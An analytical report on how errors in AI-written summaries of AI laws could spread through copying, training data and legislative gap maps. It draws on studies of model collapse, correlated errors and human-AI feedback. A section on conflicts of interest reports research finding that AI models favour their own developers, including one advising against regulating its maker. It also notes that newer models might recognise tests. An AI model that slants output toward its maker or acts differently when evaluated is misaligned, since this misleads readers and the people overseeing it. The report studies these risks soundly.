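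An incomplete summary may also do harm by keeping people from acting. A civil rights group that skips a bill because of the summary won't send anyone to the hearing. The bill then passes without the group's objection, and there is no memo or vote that anyone could later connect with the summary.

Evidence also disappears when text is deleted or replaced. Without the screenshot, there might now be little to show what Luna's summary said. Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying'* called the incident ambiguous because Luna deleted one post about it and replaced it with another. Trackers routinely replace text, since a new version of a bill often needs a new summary. To prove that a summary misled someone in March, an investigator would need the March summary, the March text of the bill and some record that the person had read the summary but not the bill.

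Disclosure rules would help a little. Jacobs (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that Defense Department officials tell Congress whether and how they used generative AI to prepare each report or briefing. The proposal would not cover summaries that congressional staff read or write themselves.

Small errors in public summaries are easy to find. Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026) is a machine-written account of the June 2026 hearing on the Congressional Research Service. It has a label warning that AI makes mistakes and a link for reporting them, yet it makes the harmless mistake of placing the hearing before a subcommittee instead of the full committee.

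The entry for the same hearing on Govly (2026), a site that follows government business, has a more serious error. It reports that "current" language models met accuracy standards about 3% of the time, but the tests date from fiscal year 2024, and accuracy was only one of the standards. Either a person or a model could have written that sentence. A member of Congress who read only this entry might conclude that today's best models get nearly every bill wrong and vote against the $1.6 million the service wants for AI staff, and nobody would be able to trace that vote to the word "current".

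Even when a policymaker's mistake matches a tracker's, the tracker may not be the cause. Someone who believes that only large developers must publish transparency reports under SB 53 could have got that idea from AGORA, LegiPlex or the California Legislature's own analysis. A fabrication would be easier to trace than an omission, which leaves nothing distinctive to search for. If a tracker invented a jail term and the same jail term appeared in a legislator's memo, the tracker would be the likely source.

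## Whether errors feed back into later laws and later summaries

An error in a summary of a law does more harm if it creates a feedback loop, making the same error more likely in later laws and summaries. Nobody appears to have documented a complete loop of this kind for AI law, but several of the links already exist.

### Three possible loops

In the copying loop, someone writes a report or a second summary from an earlier summary instead of from the law. In the training loop, summaries end up in the text that developers use to train later models. In the gap-map loop, a map of what AI law covers prompts a bill, staff use AI to draft it, and a tracker then uses AI to summarise and tag it.

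The table marks a link as "observed" if someone has documented it, "plausible" if related evidence makes it likely, and "unsupported" if there is no good evidence for it yet.

| Loop | Link | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A published summary contains an error | Observed |
| Copying | Someone works from a summary instead of the law, or alongside it | Observed |
| Copying | The same error reaches a later summary | Plausible |
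| Training | Machine summaries of laws are free to download or read online | Observed |
| Training | Developers train models on them | Plausible |
| Training | The new model repeats the error even with the law in front of it | Unsupported |
| Gap map | Researchers rank gaps in the law using machine tags | Observed |
| Gap map | Tagging errors change the ranking | Plausible |
| Gap map | A legislator introduces a bill because of the ranking | Unsupported |
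| Gap map | Staff draft bills with AI, and trackers summarise bills with AI | Observed |
| Gap map | The new bill makes the original error worse | Unsupported |

### Summaries made from other summaries

BillTrack50 is the clearest example of a tracker that builds on earlier summaries, because it gives its model the state's summary along with the bill text. Researchers also work from summaries. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes CongressRA, an AI agent that looks for bills on the major issues of a given year and checks whether they became law. It searches summaries of more than 80,000 bills introduced since 2012, so a study of AI legislation that used it could miss a bill whose summary doesn't mention AI. The summaries come from a federal website, so this example doesn't show researchers relying on unreviewed machine output.

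Other projects avoid the problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* extracted every provision "from the full primary text, never from summaries", and used professional summaries only as corroboration. State Net's model and Mathur and colleagues' question-answering system also work from the text of the law.

It is harder to show that a particular error spread by copying. The descriptions of SB 53 that link transparency reports only to large developers may have influenced one another, but people summarizing the same law could easily drop the same detail independently.

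Experiments with repeated processing give some idea of how facts change along a chain. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025), small language models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In the original version of one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips through Thai, the slab had only damaged the car. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000, and after fifty, the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation.

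Chains through French, German or Dutch preserved facts much better. A stricter prompt and less randomness in the model's output also helped. Chains that combined two models did slightly worse than either model alone through French, and fell between the two through Thai.

This test is much harsher than what most bill summaries will face. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a summary might go through two or three rewrites rather than a hundred. But summarising, unlike translation, requires leaving out most of the text. If the first summary omits SB 53's computing threshold, a second summary based on it won't include the threshold either unless someone checks the law.

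### A simple model of copying

A short formula illustrates how much copying could matter. Let x(t) be the share of summaries with an error in one round of summarising, and x(t+1) the share in the next round:

x(t+1) = (1 − d)[e + (1 − e)k·x(t)]

In this formula, e is the share of drafts with a new error, k is the share of drafts written from an earlier summary, and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. The expression in square brackets is the share of drafts with a new error plus the share with only an inherited one. Multiplying by (1 − d) removes the errors that reviewers catch.

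After enough rounds, the share stops changing. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives the long-run share:

x = (1 − d)e / [1 − (1 − d)(1 − e)k]

The table assumes that 5% of drafts contain a new error. None of these values comes from a real tracker.

| Written from earlier summaries (k) | Errors caught (d) | Long-run share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 20% | 0 | 6% |
| 80% | 0 | 21% |
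| 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 80% | 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Occasionally copying from earlier summaries hardly changes the error rate, but heavy copying without review gradually quadruples it. If 80% of summaries are based on earlier ones and 5% contain an error at first, the share with an error rises to 9% after one round and 17% after five. If nobody ever consults the law itself, every summary eventually contains an error.

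If reviewers catch half of the errors, the long-run share falls by more than half, from 21% to 4%, because an error they remove can't spread to later summaries. This assumes that reviewers compare the draft with the law. If they compare it only with the earlier summary, they may catch half of the new errors but will miss all the inherited ones, and the long-run share falls only to about 10%.

Copying would also change which errors are common. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of fabrications but only 10% of omissions, and each type starts out in 5% of drafts. If 80% of summaries are based on earlier ones, about 1% of summaries would contain fabrications and 14% would contain omissions in the long run.

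At AGORA, k is close to zero because the Emerging Technology Observatory's model drafts each summary from the document's full text. The long-run share is then (1 − d)e. New errors keep appearing but don't accumulate. For BillTrack50, k is harder to estimate because its model could work from either the bill or the state's summary.

The formula treats every earlier summary as equally likely to be the source, but people probably copy a few popular ones, so the accuracy of later summaries depends heavily on whether those few are right. It also ignores changes in the law, which can make an accurate summary wrong even if no one edits it.

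### Summaries as training data

Developers could easily collect machine summaries of laws. AGORA includes its summaries in a free bulk download, and BillTrack50 posts its summaries on pages that anyone can read. It isn't publicly known whether any developer has trained a model on them.

Developers and researchers use human-written summaries to grade models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) describes BillSum, a public dataset that launched with 22,218 bills from Congress and 1,237 from California, each with a summary written by a person. Chen and colleagues used it to grade models by having an AI judge compare each machine summary to the human one. If the human summary omitted an exemption, a model that included it might get no credit for doing so. If someone built a similar dataset from the unreviewed AI summaries on trackers' pages, any omissions in those summaries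 would become part of the standard for later models.

The best-known research on this kind of loop concerns "model collapse", in which models get worse as they learn from earlier models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models made more errors and began to produce text that the original model would never have produced.

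When models learn from other models' output, rare details disappear first. Suppose that one bill in 1,000 has a certain type of exemption, and a model learns from 500 bills. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 has the exemption. If none does, a second model that learns only from the first model's output can't recover it. An unusual exemption may be the part of a law that a reader most needs to know about.

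But in the same study, performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round of training.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues object that new text online usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors increased from one model to the next when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the original stories.

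They explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If new data are added to the old, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i², so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error, however many rounds there are.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by contrast, finds that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. The two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as avoided if the error stops growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares the mixture with the same amount of purely real data. A model's error can easily stop growing but remain higher than it would be with purely real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse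 and Countermeasures* (2026) cites work on both sides, including a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for keeping models stable.

Full collapse seems unlikely for legal summaries because the original data are statutes, which will stay on the web. A model could still be excellent overall and get one clause wrong, and these experiments were not designed to detect that kind of error.

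The training loop is weakest at its last step, because a tracker's model is given the bill's text when it writes a summary and doesn't have to rely on what it learned about the bill in training. A chatbot that answers from memory is more likely to repeat errors from its training data. If most web pages about SB 53 leave out the computing threshold, a chatbot without access to the statute may well leave it out too.

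### Gap maps and new bills

Hung and colleagues' ranking, which puts finance and health care among the most neglected sectors, could prompt a bill. No known bill has come from it, but the paper is only a few months old, and legislators seldom name the study that gave them an idea.

Some tools now make it easy to go from reading about a bill to drafting one. AI-Voyager, built for policymakers and the public (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, *AI-Voyager*, 2026), has a library of 3,653 documents, including different versions of bills. A user can filter the bills by topic, open a North Carolina bill about chatbots, read a structured summary and ask questions about it. The user can then go to another screen and arrange blocks such as "Accountability" and "Privacy" into a new policy with AI's help. The full text is available too, and the answers cite passages from it, but a user could redraft a bill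 after reading only its summary.

If AI drafts stayed close to the laws in the models' training data, they could also repeat those laws' gaps. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) ran 40 sessions in which AI personas voted on legal clauses, and measured how closely each clause resembled existing texts, including the EU AI Act and 187 national constitutions. Applying the same measure to real bills that staff drafted with AI could help test whether they stay close to existing law. Similar wording wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, because states often copy one another's laws on purpose.

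Even if legislators did act on a faulty gap map and wasted some effort, the error might shrink on its own. Suppose the model misses a third of the documents that mention finance, so finance looks more neglected than it is. Legislators respond with twenty bills on AI in banking, AGORA adds them, and finance moves down the next ranking of neglected topics.

An error that hides a gap would last longer. If false tags make "governance failure" look well covered, legislators have less reason to draft a bill about it, and the next map would still show it as covered. The error would grow only if new bills received more false tags. That could happen if AI-drafted bills used many broad terms such as "risk management", which have led MIT's model to assign false tags before. An easy first check would be to compare how often those terms appear in AI-drafted and ordinary bills.

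### When people and models learn from each other

The three loops concern documents, but errors could also build up in people's judgment. AGORA's annotators read machine drafts before they finalise a summary, and after a few hundred drafts they may start to see the points the drafts tend to emphasise as the ones that matter.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people pick up an AI system's bias, using pictures of faces. Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but the first group of 50 people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time. New participants answered "sad" about 50% of the time before they interacted with the system.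 They then saw the system's answers after giving their own, and in the final block of trials their first answers were "sad" 61% of the time.

The effect did not appear when people replaced the system in the chain. People who learned from the first group's answers said "sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group, and those who then saw this second group's answers didn't become more biased.

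The system exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced a 3-point tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it output "sad" every time, since the tilt was the only pattern it could learn. If a tracker trained a model on its annotators' tags, the model would therefore probably exaggerate bias most in tags on which annotators disagree, such as those that depend on a provision's purpose.

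As far as its documentation shows, AGORA doesn't train its model on annotators' decisions. Annotators can also check the law itself, while the participants had only a brief look at some faces. The influence can be beneficial too, since people who worked with an accurate system got better at the task. Good drafts might teach annotators to notice conditions they used to miss.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider what could happen to a whole population. In their mathematical model, people make imperfect measurements of some quantity and also consult an AI system, which in turn learns from them. They treat the system's view as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The group becomes certain of a false value if:

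(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the system's. With 100 people, both weights only have to be above .1.

The corresponding quantity in the copying formula is (1 − d)(1 − e)k, which can't exceed 1. With copying alone, the error rate therefore rises towards a ceiling and levels off. Qiu and colleagues' system can pass the threshold because it takes input from everyone at once.

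Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence is weaker than their mathematics. In a dataset of 837,989 chatbot conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards after updates to the model. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They call the evidence early-stage, and a fall in variety doesn't show that users came to believe anything false.

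Their model suits questions of judgment about law better than questions of fact. Anyone can check whether SB 53 has a computing threshold by reading one section, and shared opinion doesn't change the answer. But whether a law "addresses governance failure" is a matter of judgment. If trackers, researchers and models all adopted a loose reading of that term, nobody could refute them by citing a clause.

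### Companies that supply the models and have to obey the laws

The problems described so far could also arise with tax law or building codes. AI law may differ because the companies it regulates also make the software that describes it, whereas banks don't normally supply the software that summarises banking law. Claude assigned the labels on MIT's governance map, and OpenAI's models write entries for the OECD's incidents monitor. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI both develop models of the kind that SB 53 covers.

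Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether AI models are more lenient towards the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. AI judges then scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the striking results.

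| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | .148 |
| DeepSeek | .082 |
| Anthropic | .047 |
| OpenAI | .036 |
| Alibaba | .004 |
| Meta | −.003 |
| Google | −.011 |

A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to the others. The last three scores are too close to zero to be evidence of bias. In one published example, a DeepSeek model given an article about an accusation against DeepSeek advised against regulating the company more.

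In another test, for *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked models how likely it was that systems like themselves would lead to human-level general AI by 2035, and varied which company a post about the subject had tagged. Two GPT models gave the same estimate whether or not the company was OpenAI, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 4% lower when the company was Google.

Neither test involved summarising a law. A model has much more room for favouritism when giving an opinion on a scandal than when summarising a statute in two sentences. At the four companies whose models showed a measurable bias, the newest models were the least biased, although Finke and Casper warn that those models may have been better at recognising a test.

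Even a small bias would be a concern, however. If a model left out penalties slightly more often when a law applied to the company that made it, each summary would still look reasonable. Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect the bias they found, but a tracker's users read one entry at a time.

Researchers could test for favouritism directly, at fairly low cost, by having models from several companies summarise two sets of laws. One set would bind only the largest AI developers, and the other would bind only other businesses, such as employers that use hiring software. If the big developers' models left out more duties and penalties than other models did, but only for the first set, that would be good evidence of favouritism. The conflict of interest is real, but its effect on summaries will remain unknown until someone runs such a test.

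### Models that make the same mistakes

A second argument is that everyone may end up relying on a few models' summaries of the law. If all trackers used the same model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so a reader could not rely on comparing trackers to find them.

It isn't clear that trackers have reached that point, because most don't name their models. The projects that do, such as MIT's map, the OECD's monitor and RTR's chatbot, use models from different companies.

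Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than it should. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs.

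A newer test found the same pattern in law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On questions that some models got wrong, an average of 87% of those models chose the same wrong option. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 60%, which counts pairs of models. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

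A few of the questions were unfair because they referred to a document the models didn't have or, in one case, contained a mistake. The models also answered from memory, while a tracker's model reads the bill. But a definition in a distant section of a bill could still lead several models to make the same mistake, just as a plausible wrong answer does.

A second model that reviews a tracker's summaries will catch fewer of the first model's errors than its own accuracy suggests, so d in the copying formula will be lower than the tracker's staff expect. Kim and colleagues found this when they had models grade other models. The graders gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from their own company, because they marked a wrong answer as right if they would have made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are enough to explain this result, so it isn't good evidence that models simply prefer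 their own writing, which researchers have also worried about.

People also make the same mistakes as one another, and neither study measured how often people choose the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues do, though, cite research on creative tasks in which models' responses were much more alike than people's. This argument isn't specific to AI law, since a tracker of tax bills would have the same problem. The conflict of interest is the only argument here that applies specifically to AI law.

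### Human summaries have misled lawyers before

Sceptics can point out that lawyers spread errors through summaries long before computers. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), one side relied on the headnote of an earlier case, a short summary that an editor or court official adds at the top of a published decision. The US Supreme Court replied that a headnote is not the court's own work, and that this one was a misinterpretation of the decision.

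A more famous headnote did have a lasting influence. The published report of *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) begins with a statement that corporations count as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. The chief justice had said so before the lawyers argued the case, but the Court's opinion decided the dispute on other grounds. Later decisions still cited the case as authority for the point. This is close to a complete feedback loop, from a summary written by a person into the law itself.

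Journalists and advocates do it too, as when MultiState's count of 1,200 bills became a count of 1,200 laws.

The best answer to the sceptics is that machines change the speed and pattern of errors. A model that makes a systematic error repeats it in every entry it writes, whereas an editor's misreading of one case affects only that case. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) cites a LexisNexis product that offers AI-powered surveys of the law in all 50 states "within minutes", which is faster than anyone can check them.

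But a tracker can also correct a recurring error in all its summaries at once. If staff discover that their model omits computing thresholds, they can change the prompt and rerun every summary overnight. The *Santa Clara* headnote, by contrast, has been in print since the 1880s. Rerunning the model doesn't update existing copies, though, so a report that someone pasted last month's summary into will still have the old version.

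### Whether the law itself stops the loop

The strongest protection against all three loops is that the law stays public. A summary of SB 53 can always be compared with the statute, whereas a false rumour may have no original to check. In the copying formula, anyone who opens the statute lowers k, and a reviewer who compares a draft with the statute raises d.

AI law is less settled than most law, which weakens this protection a little. Besides changing deadlines, the EU's amendments of July 2026 added prohibitions, including one on "nudifier" systems, according to Virgolin and colleagues. A summary of the AI Act's banned uses that was complete in June was therefore incomplete in August. Still, each version of a law is fixed once legislators adopt it, so a summary with a date and a link to the right version remains easy to check.

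Courts and lawyers also read the law, and some of them now use AI. Manrique and colleagues cite a survey of 3,152 employees of Colombia's courts in which about one in three had used it. In the researchers' own tests, only about half of the legal rules that models cited were correct. But if one side in a lawsuit relies on a bad summary or a wrong citation, the other side's lawyers are paid to find the mistake.

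Courts never interpret most of the bills a tracker summarises, because most state bills fail, though a misleading summary may have affected which ones failed. Laws that pass can also go years without a ruling, and only California's Attorney General can sue to enforce SB 53's penalties. A company that decides from a summary that the law doesn't apply to it may never be challenged by someone who has read the statute.
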